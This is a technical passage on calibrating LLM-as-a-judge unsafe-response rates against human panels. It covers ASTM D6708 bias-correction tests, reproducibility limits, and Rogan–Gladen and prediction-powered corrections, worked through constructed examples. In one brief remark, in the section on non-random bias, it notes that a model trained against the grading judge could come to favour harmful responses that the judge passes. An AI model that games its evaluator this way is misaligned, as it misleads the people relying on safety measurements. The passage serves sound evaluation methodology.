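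Random error in the judge results, X, makes the fitted slope too flat. Suppose a judge's true unsafe rates for ten sets are 5%, 6%, 7% and so on up to 14%, and the human rates are 1.2 times as high. Each measured average has a standard error of 2 points. The judge's laboratories probably overrated the set with the highest measured judge result by chance, so the human result for that set will be lower than its judge result suggests. The lowest judge result is probably an underestimate, for the same reason. These errors spread the points out horizontally without changing the underlying relationship, so a line fitted through them tends to have a slope below 1.2.

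The slope shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of the variance in X that is real:

ordinary slope ≈ true slope × var(true X) / [var(true X) + s_X²]

The true rates in this example have a variance of 9.17 and the error variance is 4, so ordinary regression would typically produce a line near 3.5 + 0.84X, although the true relation between the two methods is 1.2X. Collecting more sets from the same narrow range wouldn't help, because the error's share of the variance would stay the same. The effect is small in the main ten-set example because the judge's results range from 5% to 50%. Ordinary regression gives a slope of 1.190 there, compared with 1.205 from D6708.

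*Is the Bland-Altman plot method useful without inferences* gives the algebraic reason. The measured values satisfy

Y = a + bX + (error in Y − b × error in X)

The measured X contains the same error that appears in the brackets, so X and the combined error are correlated. Ordinary regression requires them to be uncorrelated.

Ordinary regression also gives different answers depending on which method goes on which axis. In the ten-set example, regressing the human results on the judge's gives a slope of 1.190. Regressing the judge's results on the humans' gives 0.823, or 1.215 when inverted. *Least-squares fit to a straight line* (2011) notes that the two slopes multiply to r², the squared correlation, whereas they should multiply to 1 if both regressions described the same line. If a laboratory converted a judge's result of 50% to the human scale with the first regression and back with the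 second, it would get 49.5%. With D6708's line, it would get 50%.

ASTM designed this symmetry into the procedure. The same problem arises in calibrating brain scans for amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. *Considerations for Performing Level-2 Centiloid Transformations for Amyloid PET SUVR values* proposes Deming regression because it gives the same line whichever measurement is the predictor.

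Deming regression is the standard way to fit a line when both variables contain error. According to *A Novel Two-stage Deming Regression Framework* (2024), the simple version assumes that each method's error variance is the same for every observation. The generalised version allows the error variance to differ between observations, if it is known. Estimation of the generalised version builds on York's equations, which Williamson later corrected and improved.

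D6708's line is a generalised Deming fit to the set means. *Bivariate least squares linear regression* (2011), which follows York, describes such a fit as minimising the sum of the squared distances of the observed points from the line, with each distance measured relative to the point's errors. CSS₂ is this sum. When every error is the same size, as in the ten-set example, the fit minimises the squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line. York's basic set-up assumes that the true points lie exactly on the line. Response sets with their own biases break this assumption, so D6708 tests for set-specific bias after choosing a correction.

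A Deming fit needs outside information about the errors, at least their ratio. *Pairwise Agreement Among Field-Based Body-Fat Estimation Methods in Physically Active Adults* had no repeat measurements and no other estimate of each method's error, so the study tried five ratios, from 0.25 to 4, and treated the results as a check on its assumptions. D6708 gets the errors from the interlaboratory study, which is one of the main reasons to design that study carefully. The ratio matters little when the sets are as widely spread as those in the ten-set example, where raising it from 0.25 to 4 changes the slope only from 1.211 to 1.197.

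Clinical chemists often use Passing–Bablok regression when they need more protection against outliers. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* describes its slope as a shifted median of the slopes between all pairs of points. On the constructed data that median is 1.2, but the method does not use the separate standard errors, which take a lot of work to obtain in a D6708 study.

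### The tests

The first test compares the line with no correction. The 2021 edition of the *Standard Practice for Statistical Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement* gives it as

F = [(CSS₀ − CSS₂) / 2] / [CSS₂ / (S − 2)]

where S is the number of response sets. The top is the improvement for each of the line's two terms, and the bottom is the scatter that remains around the line. The laboratory compares F with the 95th percentile of the F distribution with 2 and S − 2 degrees of freedom. If F is smaller, it makes no correction. For the ten sets, F is 50.5/0.768, or 65.8, and the threshold is 4.46, so some correction is worthwhile.

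The next two ratios help the laboratory decide which correction to use:

t₁ = √{(CSS₀ − CSS₁) / [CSS₂ / (S − 2)]}

t₂ = √{(CSS₁ − CSS₂) / [CSS₂ / (S − 2)]}

CSS₁ is the smaller of CSS₁ₐ and CSS₁b, which here is 7.79, the value for the factor. Despite the numbering, the laboratory checks t₂ first, which measures how much the line improves on the best single-term correction. The laboratory uses the line if t₂ exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with S − 2 degrees of freedom. For the ten sets, t₂ is 1.46 and the threshold is 2.306, so the data don't justify a second term.

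The laboratory then compares t₁, which measures how much the best single-term correction improves on no correction, with the same threshold. Here t₁ is 11.4, so a single term is enough. The factor has a smaller CSS than the constant, so the laboratory multiplies the judge's results by 1.288. The 2008 and 2015 editions use the same tests and thresholds.

F can also pass when neither t₁ nor t₂ does. Suppose ten sets give CSS₀ = 18, CSS₁ = 13 and CSS₂ = 8. F is 5.0, above its threshold of 4.46, but t₁ and t₂ are both 2.24, just below their threshold of 2.306. ASTM's rule is then to use the line, even though the procedure favours simplicity, probably because the evidence for some correction is already strong and neither half of the improvement can account for it alone. This should be uncommon, because t₁² + t₂² always equals 2F, so with ten sets it can only happen when F is between 4.46 and 5.32.

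Other approaches test each bias separately. Magari (2000), in *Evaluating Agreement between Two Analytical Methods in Clinical Chemistry*, estimates the constant and proportional biases by weighted least squares, tests each one, and uses the results to help choose a remedy. For AI grading, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) similarly lists possible sources of the differences between human and LLM judgments and calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that a given source has no effect. These tests can help explain why an LLM judge disagrees with people. But in the example with sums of 18, 13 and 8, a laboratory that tested the two terms one at a time, in the order D6708 uses, might conclude that neither was needed.

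The rules are weak at choosing between a constant and a factor. A laboratory takes whichever has the smaller CSS, without testing whether the difference could be due to chance. If every calibration set has a judge's result between 20% and 30%, adding 7.5 points and multiplying by 1.3 give predictions that differ by at most 1.5 points, so a little noise could determine which one the laboratory chooses. But at a judge's result of 5%, the constant predicts 12.5% and the factor predicts 6.5%.

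When the procedure selects no correction, ASTM supplies wording for laboratories to publish, which begins "No bias-correction considered in Practice D6708 can further improve the agreement". Failing to detect a bias is not enough to establish that. If the humans' true rates were 2 points higher than the judge's on every set, a study with ten sets and standard errors of 2 points would miss the bias about two times in three. An AI laboratory should also publish the estimated difference and its uncertainty.

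### The chosen correction may not be the true one

The human results in the ten-set example came from the line 3 + 1.2X with noise added, so the true relation has both a constant and a factor. D6708 chose the factor alone, even though the arithmetic was correct. A study of this size would detect a constant of 3 points less than a quarter of the time, because the errors in the results are too large and the judge's lowest result is 5%.

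Here are the three corrections alongside the relation that generated the data:

| Judge (%) | Constant | Factor | Line | True relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 25 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 50 | 58.5 | 64.4 | 63.1 | 63.0 |
| 80 | 88.5 | 103.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Between 5% and 50%, the range of the calibration sets, the factor is never wrong by more than 2.6 points. That is about as good as can be expected from these data, and it makes the factor a reasonable correction for a laboratory that only needs predictions in that range. The fitted line happens to be almost exactly right, but a laboratory couldn't know that without knowing how the data were made. Different noise could easily have given the line a constant of 0 or 6.

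The factor does worse outside the range. At a judge's result of 80%, it predicts that humans will find 103% of the responses unsafe. The fitted line has the same fault, passing 100% once the judge's result exceeds about 80.6%. Any relation between two percentages has to bend before it passes 100%. ASTM tells users to check that a predicted result is within the scope of the other method.

The error at the bottom of the range is less obvious than an impossible result like 103%, and it is probably more important for AI safety. Suppose a company may release a system only if humans would find fewer than 5% of its responses unsafe. The judge flags 2%, the factor raises that to 2.6%, and the system passes. The true relation gives 5.4%, so the system should have failed.

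### When a factor makes sense

ASTM allows a proportional correction only when the property can't be negative and a value of zero has a physical meaning. The concentration of benzene in gasoline qualifies, since zero means no benzene. A percentage of unsafe responses also qualifies. An average mark on a harm scale from 1 to 5 doesn't, because the scale has no zero. If a laboratory relabelled the same marks 0 to 4, the best factor would change even though the graders had done nothing differently.

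ASTM also strongly recommends, but doesn't require, that the highest Y be at least twice the lowest, probably so that a factor can be distinguished from a constant. The ten sets easily meet this recommendation, with human results from 11% to 61%. The sets with judge's results between 20% and 30% would not, whether the true correction was a constant or a factor.

Satisfying these conditions doesn't make a factor plausible for a particular judge. A factor turns zero into zero, so it implies that humans will find nothing unsafe in a set where the judge flags nothing. In the check of GPT-4o-mini described earlier, the humans found 13 unsafe responses among the 100 that the judge had passed. If that rate held in a set with no flags, 13% of the responses would be unsafe, but the corrected estimate would still be zero. A laboratory with evidence like this should be suspicious of a factor even if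 the factor has the smallest CSS.

The choice can also depend on whether the laboratory reports the percentage of unsafe responses or the percentage of safe ones. In the ten-set example, the judge's safe percentages run from 95 down to 50 and the humans' from 89 down to 39. The CSS stays the same for no correction, a constant and a line, but rises from 7.79 to 34.3 for the factor. The constant, with a CSS of 16.8, is now the best single-term correction. t₂ is then 3.73, above 2.306, so the procedure chooses the line.

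The same transcripts and labels can therefore lead to different corrections, depending on whether the laboratory analyses the unsafe or the safe percentages. A factor on the unsafe percentages forces the methods to agree when nothing is unsafe, while a factor on the safe percentages forces them to agree when everything is unsafe. The constructed relation comes much closer to the first assumption than to the second. Both percentages satisfy ASTM's conditions and the recommendation about the range, so these don't help a laboratory choose between them. A laboratory should decide which percentage to analyse before it sees the results, and it would be sensible to analyse the other one too. If the two analyses lead to different classes, the choice of a factor depends partly on an arbitrary convention.

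### Deciding what counts as a small bias

The tests show whether a bias is detectable, not whether it is large enough to matter. With ten sets, a constant difference and typical remaining scatter, F reaches significance at an average difference of about 2.7 points if the standard errors are 2 points, and at about 0.27 points if they are 0.2 points. Six laboratories could achieve standard errors of 0.2 points if they compared two automated judges whose results varied between laboratories by only half a point.

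ASTM wants users to decide the smallest bias of practical concern before the study begins. The formulas for F, t₁ and t₂ don't include that number, so the laboratory has to apply it separately. If the laboratory chooses the number after seeing the results, it can pick one that justifies whether or not it wants to make a correction.

For AI grading, the threshold below which a bias doesn't matter should apply at the unsafe rate where someone will make a decision. A constant correction changes every result by the same amount, but the factor of 1.288 adds 1.4 points to a judge's result of 5% and 14.4 points to a result of 50%. If a laboratory had decided in advance that a bias under 5 points didn't matter, it could ignore the correction for systems that the judge rates below about 17% unsafe, but not for those above. A company with a 5% ceiling on the unsafe rate would need a much smaller threshold,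 and calibration sets with unsafe rates near 5% to find out whether the bias exceeded that threshold.

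## How far can two results still differ after correction?

The two methods still won't match exactly after applying the correction chosen using D6708. In the ten-set example, multiplying the judge's averages by 1.288 leaves them up to 4.6 points away from the human averages. Laboratories need to know whether grading error alone could explain the remaining differences. They also need to know how far apart two single results can be, since most users of the correction will have one result from one laboratory rather than an average over six.

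### Is the remaining difference only noise?

The CSS of the chosen correction is also the statistic for this test. If grading error is the only source of disagreement, the CSS follows a chi-square distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors. Its degrees of freedom are the number of sets, S, minus the number of fitted terms: S for no correction, S − 1 for a constant or a factor, and S − 2 for a line. With ten sets and a factor, grading error alone would give a CSS of about 9, and the actual value is 7.79.

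The 2008 edition of the *Standard Practice for Statistical Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement* is inconsistent about the threshold. One clause sets it at the 99th percentile of the chi-square distribution, but the next, on what to do after a failure, refers to the 95th. The 2015 edition and ASTM's *D6708 − 21* (2021) use the 95th in both places. For nine degrees of freedom, the 99th percentile is 21.67 and the 95th is 16.92, so the example passes under either threshold.

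If the CSS exceeds the threshold, there is probably a set-specific bias, which none of the corrections can remove. Passing the test is weaker evidence that there is no such bias. If set-specific biases in a study like this one had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, about the same as the grading error in each comparison, the test would miss them about half the time with the threshold at the 95th percentile and about 70% of the time at the 99th. A pass also doesn't mean that the methods agree closely, because noisy graders have large standard errors, which make the CSS small.

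The later editions also require a check on the shape of the residuals (the remaining differences, each divided by its expected standard deviation), even when the CSS passes. The 2008 edition required it only after a failure. The recommended tool is again the Anderson–Darling test for normality. ISO (2023) gives the statistic in its final draft as

A² = −N − (1/N) Σ (2i − 1) [ln F(xᵢ) + ln(1 − F(x_{N+1−i}))]

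Here the N values are sorted from smallest to largest, and F is the normal distribution with their average and standard deviation. For small samples, ISO multiplies A² by 1 + 0.75/N + 2.25/N². The usual limit at the 5% level is about 0.75. The limit of 1.12 for proficiency-test results corresponds to roughly the 1% level. The ten residuals in the example give 0.44, so they pass.

### The limit for two single results

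Suppose one laboratory runs the judge once on a response set and gets X, and another has a human panel grade the same set and gets Y. After correction, the difference between them is

D = Y − (a + bX)

The constant a adds no random error, but the factor multiplies the error in X by b. The two laboratories work independently, so their variances add:

Var(D) = s_RY² + b² s_RX²

where s_RX and s_RY are the reproducibility standard deviations of the two methods. If the errors are roughly normal, D exceeds 1.96 of its own standard deviations, in either direction, about 5% of the time. That is the between-methods reproducibility:

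R_XY = 1.96 × √(s_RY² + b² s_RX²)

Each method's own limit is R = 1.96 × √2 × s_R, so s_R² = R² / (2 × 1.96²). Substituting this for both methods cancels the 1.96 and gives D6708's formula:

R_XY = √[(R_Y² + b² R_X²) / 2]

If b is 1 and both methods have the same R, then R_XY equals R, so comparing a corrected judge result with a human one is as precise as comparing two human results.

In the ten-set example, every average has a standard error of 2 points. If six laboratories each supplied one result per set, a single result has a standard deviation of 2 × √6, or 4.9 points. R_X and R_Y are then both 13.6 points, and

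R_XY = 13.6 × √[(1 + 1.288²) / 2] = 15.7 points

The formula treats a and b as exactly known, although the laboratories estimated them from ten noisy sets. The standard error of the factor, 1.288, is about 0.033, which is worth 1.7 points when the judge's result is 50%. Including it would raise the limit there from 15.7 to 16.0 points. The increase is small, but averaging many corrected results won't remove this error, because if the factor is too high, every corrected result is too high. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the procedure chose the wrong class of correction, which mattered more in the example at low unsafe rates.

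R_X and R_Y are estimates too. When ISO calculates a standard deviation from a published R with 30 degrees of freedom, it divides R by 2.888 instead of 2.77 to allow for this uncertainty. With the same allowance, R_XY in the example would be 16.3 points.

### What a limit of 15.7 points allows

If a judge gives 30%, the corrected result is 38.6%. ASTM lets users build an interval of ±R_XY around a corrected result, which should contain a single result from the other method about 95% of the time. For this corrected result, the interval runs from 22.9% to 54.3%.

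If a human panel elsewhere gets 50% for the same responses, neither laboratory has reason to suspect the other of a mistake. If the panel gets 56%, the difference is 17.4 points, which should happen less than one time in 20 when both laboratories work correctly. It's then worth checking whether one of them used the wrong prompt or misread the rubric, although some differences of that size will occur by chance.

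The laboratories can't conclude that two results are the same just because they fall within the 15.7-point limit. A corrected judge result of 38.6% and a human result of 50% are consistent with perfect agreement, but also with a real discrepancy of 11 points or more. The laboratories would need more results to tell which is true.

The same limit applies to comparisons between models. Suppose one laboratory's judge gives model A 20%, or 25.8% after correction, and another laboratory's human panel gives model B 38%. Grading error alone could produce the remaining 12-point gap, so the results don't show that model A is safer. The threshold for this comparison is a little higher than 15.7 points, because the two models' responses differ and each batch is only a sample of what its model would produce. A single laboratory that graded both models with the same judge could detect a much smaller gap,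 since its tendency to be strict or lenient would mostly cancel out.

A constant limit doesn't work near zero. A judge's result of 2% becomes 2.6% after correction, and subtracting 15.7 points gives a negative percentage. D6708 evaluates R_Y at the level of the predicted result, because many methods are more precise at low levels. If single results from both methods had a standard deviation of only 1 point at low unsafe rates, R_XY would be 3.2 points. The interval would still extend to 5.8%, so the laboratory couldn't be confident that a human panel would put the system below a 5% ceiling.

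### One set where the judge is stricter

Suppose the humans had rated the eighth set 34% unsafe instead of 49%, with everything else unchanged. The judge rated that set 40% unsafe, so it would be 6 points stricter than the humans there, although it is more lenient on the other nine sets.

The earlier steps don't reveal the problem. The correlation falls from 0.99 to 0.94, which passes easily. The procedure still finds that some correction is worthwhile (F is 8.3 against a threshold of 4.46) and still chooses a factor:

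| | Original data | Eighth human score changed to 34 |
|---|---|---|
| CSS, no correction | 107.1 | 101.5 |
| CSS, constant | 16.8 | 40.3 |
| CSS, factor | 7.79 | 33.9 |
| CSS, line | 6.14 | 32.9 |
| Factor chosen | 1.288 | 1.239 |
| Threshold (95th percentile) | 16.92 | 16.92 |
| Result | pass | fail |

The eighth set alone contributes 23.9 of the 33.9, and the correction makes its error larger. The judge's uncorrected score of 40% was 6 points too high. Multiplying it by 1.239 gives 49.6%, which is 15.6 points too high. A laboratory that looked only at the overall improvement, from 101.5 to 33.9, would miss this.

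### After a failed test

ASTM suggests that laboratories look for the cause, restrict the correction to a narrower class of materials, or find out whether they can reasonably treat the set-specific biases as random.

To find the cause, the laboratories have to read the responses on which the graders disagreed. ASTM says little about this because it considers the issues typically not statistical. For example, the eighth set might contain fiction about crime, which the judge flags and the humans don't. If the laboratories rewrite the judge's prompt to deal with fiction, they have a new evaluation method and need to run it on all ten sets to find out what else changed.

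The CSS can also be too high when nothing is unusual about the responses, either because the laboratories underestimated their standard errors or because the relation between the methods is a curve. A plot of the residuals against the judge's results would help to identify a curve, since the residuals would tend to have one sign in the middle of the range and the other at both ends. One isolated residual, as in the altered example, suggests that the cause is in that set.

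Without the eighth set, the factor is 1.300 and the CSS is 7.1, well below the threshold of 15.51 for eight degrees of freedom. But ASTM warns laboratories not to exclude an outlier after the fact on statistical grounds alone. They need other evidence that it belongs to "a separate and identifiable class". If the eighth set is the only one that consists of fiction, they could exclude it and narrow the correction's scope by stating that it doesn't apply to fiction. They would also have to find a replacement, because nine sets are too few. If the eighth set looks just like the others, it has to stay, since future sets may deviate in the same way.

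The remaining option is to treat the set-specific biases as an extra source of random error and widen the limit. Under the 2024 edition of the *Standard Practice for Statistical Assessment and Improvement of Expected Agreement*, R_XY is meaningful only if there are no observable set-specific biases or if they vary like random effects. D6708 uses the Anderson–Darling test to check the second condition. For the altered data, the statistic is 1.17, far above the threshold of 0.75, because nine residuals lie close together and one is far below them. The procedure therefore ends without an R_XY. ASTM interprets this outcome to mean that the methods are probably not measuring the same property for at least some materials. The laboratories would stop even earlier under ISO's final draft, which tests the shape of the residuals before testing for set-specific bias.

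Applying the wider limit to the altered data anyway would give 18.5 points instead of 15.3. If the factor were right for ordinary sets, differences would exceed 18.5 points about 2% of the time on those sets and about 35% of the time on sets like the eighth.

### Adding set-specific bias to the limit

The wider limit is appropriate when the extra disagreement is spread over many sets. Suppose the laboratories had obtained the original ten pairs of averages with standard errors of 1 point instead of 2. The factor would still be 1.288 and the Anderson–Darling statistic 0.44. But every weight would be four times as large, so the CSS would be 31.2 and the chi-square test would fail. Grading error could no longer explain the same differences.

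When the standard errors are the same for every set, the extra variance is

τ² = (s_Y² + b² s_X²) × (CSS − ν) / ν

where ν is the degrees of freedom. If grading error were the only source of disagreement, CSS would be about equal to ν and τ² would be about zero. The limit becomes

R_XY = √[(R_Y² + b² R_X²) / 2 + 1.96² τ²]

D6708's version gives the same answer in this case and averages over the sets when their standard errors differ. In the example, τ is 2.6 points, and R_XY rises from 7.8 to 9.3 points. ASTM warns that the increase can be much larger.

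Ten sets give only a rough estimate of τ. Its 95% interval here runs from 1.3 to 5.3 points, which corresponds to an R_XY of 8.2 to 13.0. This uncertainty is a good reason to follow ASTM's advice that studies with set-specific biases may need many more than ten materials, of more varied types.

Averaging results from more laboratories also doesn't reduce this part of the error. If hundreds of laboratories graded one new response set with both methods, averaging would almost eliminate their grading errors, but the bias specific to that set would remain.

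### When the bias isn't random

Treating a bias as random assumes that the biases of current and future sets are like independent draws from one distribution. That may be reasonable for ten mixed batches of ordinary chatbot conversations, where many small features of the responses bias the judge in different directions. It is implausible if the bias varies with something a laboratory could name in advance, such as the language or the type of attack.

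The Anderson–Darling test distinguishes these cases poorly. Suppose five of the ten sets are in Hindi and five in English, with the same standard errors as in the original example. After correction by a factor of 1.288, the human scores are 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 points above the judge's on the Hindi sets and below them by the same amounts on the English sets, so the language determines the sign of every residual. The CSS is 32.7, so the chi-square test fails, but the Anderson–Darling statistic is 0.52, which is low enough for the residuals to count as random. D6708 would then allow an R_XY of 18.8 points.

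That limit would mislead a laboratory that grades only in Hindi, because the judge's scores would be 5.6 points too low on average, however many Hindi sets the laboratory graded. If the biases were random, with the standard deviation of 5.3 points that the formula gives, their average over ten new sets would typically be within about 2 points of zero. Adding a separate constant for each language would reduce the CSS to 3.2, though applying D6708 to each language would require at least ten sets in each.

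Attack types are also not a random sample. Attackers look for prompts that work, and developers may train a model against the same judge that later grades it. Such training could favour harmful responses that the judge passes, so the bias on new sets would tend to run in one direction. The biases in the calibration study would then be a poor guide to those sets, even if they looked random.

The laboratories should therefore record the language, attack type and source model of each set before the study. They should then compare the residuals across those groups, whatever the Anderson–Darling result. ISO also expects users of a correction to track the differences between the methods over time on control charts, which plot successive results against fixed limits. A long run of differences with the same sign on Hindi sets would reveal the bias even if none exceeded 18.8 points.

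### Bland–Altman limits

The limits of agreement in a Bland–Altman plot are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. In the original ten-set data, the human scores average 8.5 points above the judge's and the standard deviation of the differences is 3.9, so the limits are 0.9 and 16.1 points.

These limits are 7.6 points on either side of the average, about half of R_XY, but they describe averages over six laboratories. Two single results would differ by much more. The limits also assume a constant bias, but in these data the average difference rises from 5.6 points for the five lowest judge results to 11.4 for the five highest. Analysts can let the limits change with the level of the results, which is closer to how D6708 corrects bias with a factor or a line.

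Calculating the limits from single results would avoid the problem with averages, but AI studies usually have only one judge set-up and one human panel. Suppose that, as in the first section's example, results have a standard deviation of 2 points between laboratories and 1 point within a laboratory. If each laboratory is equally strict on every set, its strictness affects only the average difference. The limits would then be about 2.8 points on either side of that average, whereas R_XY for two newly chosen laboratories would be about 6.2 points.

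Unlike the simple formula for R_XY, Bland–Altman limits widen automatically when the bias varies from set to set, because they are calculated from the observed differences. In the altered data they run from −4.7 to 18.7 points. R_XY is calculated from each method's own reproducibility and includes set-specific bias only if the chi-square test fails. Laboratories with the individual results from a D6708 study could use both approaches by pairing single judge results with single human results and counting how many corrected differences exceed R_XY. If far more than 5% do, the limit omits some source of difference.

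### Estimating everything together

D6708 works in stages, and each stage treats the answers from the previous one as settled. A hierarchical model estimates the correction, the differences between laboratories and the set-specific biases at once. A simple version, for the result of laboratory j on set i, is

judge: Xᵢⱼ = μᵢ + uⱼ + error

humans: Yᵢⱼ = a + bμᵢ + dᵢ + vⱼ + error

Here μᵢ is the level of the set on the judge's scale, uⱼ and vⱼ are how strict each laboratory is, and dᵢ is the set-specific bias. The model treats uⱼ, vⱼ and dᵢ as draws from distributions whose spreads it estimates from the data. The spread of dᵢ is τ.

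The hierarchical model avoids a sudden change at the chi-square threshold. With the original standard errors, R_XY rises from 15.7 to 16.8 points when the CSS goes from 16.8 to 17.0, although the evidence for set-specific bias is almost the same. The hierarchical model can allow for some set-specific bias in both cases. A Bayesian version can also include the uncertainty in a, b and τ, which R_XY leaves out, when predicting a new result.

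The model can also estimate the bias of an individual set. In the example with standard errors of 1 point, the human result on the first set is 4.6 points above the corrected judge result. With τ at 2.6 points, the model would estimate that set's bias at about 3.2 points and treat the rest as grading error. This estimate is useful if laboratories plan to reuse the same response set with the judge alone, but for a new set the best guess for dᵢ is still zero.

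If biases follow language, analysts can add a term for each language, and dᵢ then covers only the variation within a language. But they have to think of the term themselves, and without it the model would treat the Hindi and English biases as random, as D6708 does. The model can also separate a strict laboratory from an unusual set when some laboratories grade only half of the sets, as long as enough of the sets they grade overlap.

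The disadvantage is that the answer depends more on modelling choices. Six laboratories provide little information about how much laboratories differ in general, and ten sets provide little about τ. In a Bayesian model, the priors on these spreads can therefore noticeably change the width of the final interval. Two analysts with the same D6708 data should get the same R_XY, but they may get different intervals if their priors differ. Organisations that need a fixed rule for settling disputes have reason to prefer R_XY, as long as the set-specific biases look random.

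## What changes when graders give pass or fail labels?

D6708 uses the data to choose between correcting by a constant, a factor or a line. But when a grader marks each response only as safe or unsafe, the way its errors add up rules out some of these corrections before anyone collects data.

A grader that gives pass or fail labels can err by passing an unsafe response or flagging a safe one. Its sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it passes. The calculations below treat the human labels as correct, so they don't account for errors in those labels.

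### Fixed error rates give a straight line

Suppose a share θ of the responses is unsafe. The judge correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × θ and wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ). Adding the two gives the unsafe rate that the judge should report on average:

x = (1 − specificity) + Jθ

Here J is Youden's J, which equals sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags safe and unsafe responses at the same rate.

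A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has a J of 0.75, so x = 5% + 0.75θ:

| True unsafe rate (%) | Judge's expected rate (%) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | +2.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 35 | −5 |
| 60 | 50 | −10 |
| 100 | 80 | −20 |

This judge overstates the share of unsafe responses from a well-behaved model and understates it for a badly behaved one, even though its error rates are the same for both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the point at which the bias changes sign. Expressed as the true share of unsafe responses, it is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, here 0.05/0.25, or 20%.

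Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (x + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 30% of responses, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.75, or 33.3%. If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.70, or 28.6%. A small change in specificity can therefore change whether the laboratory should adjust the judge's result up or down.

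In D6708's terms, the correction is a line with a slope of 1/J and a constant of −(1 − specificity)/J. For the first judge, that is 1.33x minus 6.7 points. The constant is zero only if the judge never flags a safe response, in which case the correction simply multiplies x by 1/sensitivity. The factor of 1.288 in the ten-set example would imply a judge with no false alarms and a sensitivity of 78%.

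If the error rates are fixed, a constant, non-zero bias can't hold exactly. A constant correction needs a slope of 1, which requires J to be 1, and then the judge makes no mistakes and the constant is zero. A constant correction can still be a good approximation over a narrow range of true rates. Between 40% and 44%, for example, the bias moves from −5 to −6 points, so adding 5.5 is wrong by at most half a point. If a D6708 study leads to a constant correction, the laboratory should check whether its response sets were too similar to reveal the slope.

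For a judge that does better than chance, the equation also requires the line to have a slope of at least 1 and a constant no greater than 0. The human results in the ten-set example came from 3 + 1.2X, and that positive constant would require a specificity above 100%. A laboratory that found such a line in real data would learn that the human raters also raise false alarms, or that the judge's error rates change from set to set.

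x also has limits. The first judge's expected result can't fall below 5% or rise above 80%. If the judge flags 2% of a large set, the correction gives −4%. The laboratory probably has the wrong specificity for that set, and rounding the −4% up to zero hides the problem.

Lee and colleagues extend the correction to scales with more than two grades, using a table of how often the judge mistakes each grade for each of the others. They simulated 1,000 papers with six grades and a judge that favoured the middle grades. The judge put about 312 papers in one middle grade that should have held 250. The correction lowered that count to about 265 but raised its standard error from 2.4 papers to 11.8. A harm scale from 1 to 5 would require a laboratory to estimate 20 error probabilities, some of them for grades that may be rare.

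### Correcting a batch with some human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's unsafe rate without requiring its sensitivity or specificity. Humans label a random subset of the responses the judge has graded. The laboratory subtracts the judge's unsafe rate on that subset from the human rate, then adds the difference to the judge's rate on the remaining responses.

Suppose the batch has 3,000 responses and humans label 300 of them. They label 95 as unsafe (31.7%), while the judge flags 84 of the same 300 (28.0%). The judge flags 816 of the other 2,700 (30.2%). PPI adds the 3.7-point difference on the subset to this 30.2%, giving an estimate of 33.9%.

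PPI applies a constant correction, although the judge's bias varies with the unsafe rate. This works because PPI uses the constant only for the batch in which the laboratory estimated it, and the bias within one batch is a single number. The laboratory can estimate that number from a random subset of the batch without assuming anything about the judge's error rates. A second batch with a different unsafe rate would need a different constant.

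PPI++ adds a slope, λ:

estimate = human rate on the subset + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the subset)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same form with λ = 1/J if the same subset supplies the error rates, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows. In the example, suppose the judge flagged 76 of the 95 unsafe responses and 8 of the 205 safe ones. J is then 0.76 on the subset, and the methods compare as follows:

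| Method | Slope λ | Estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 31.7 |
| PPI++ | 0.74 | 33.3 |
| PPI | 1 | 33.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.31 | 34.6 |

All four start from the human rate on the subset. The judge flagged a smaller share of the subset than of the rest, and the four differ in how much they adjust the human rate to account for this.

### Why there are two different slopes

Take 3,000 responses of which exactly 1,000 are unsafe, and the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 800 of the unsafe responses and 100 of the safe ones, which makes 900 flags, or 30%. It passes 2,100 responses, of which 200 are unsafe. A flagged response therefore has an 88.9% chance of being unsafe, and a passed response has a 9.5% chance. The difference, 0.79, is the slope for predicting an individual label from the judge's label. In general it is

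Jθ(1 − θ) / [x(1 − x)]

Correcting a group's rate requires a different slope. If the share of truly unsafe responses is one percentage point higher in one group than in another, the judge flags 0.75 points more. To convert a difference in the judge's rates back to a difference in true rates, a laboratory divides by 0.75, which gives a slope of 1.33.

The difference comes from the source of the variation. When a random subset has fewer flags than the rest of the batch, part of the shortfall comes from chance in the judge's mistakes, so the subset's true unsafe rate is probably lower by less than the shortfall. PPI++ therefore uses the slope of 0.79, reduced slightly because the judge's rate on the rest is also an estimate. With 2,700 other responses and 300 labels, the best λ is 0.9 × 0.79, or 0.71. (The table above has 0.74 because it uses the counts from that subset.) When two large groups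 differ in their flagged rates, chance explains almost none of the gap. The judge's mistakes have made a real difference look smaller, so the correction has to enlarge it.

Using the wrong slope can cause a large error. If the same judge flags 60% of a new model's responses, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 73.3%, while applying the old chances of 88.9% and 9.5% gives only 57.1%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, 73.3% is right, because a flag is more likely to be correct when more responses are unsafe. Fiedler shows that PPI++ would also need a slope of 1/J to correct a new model with another model's labels, and would then be identical to Rogan–Gladen. This correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same between models, which may not be true.

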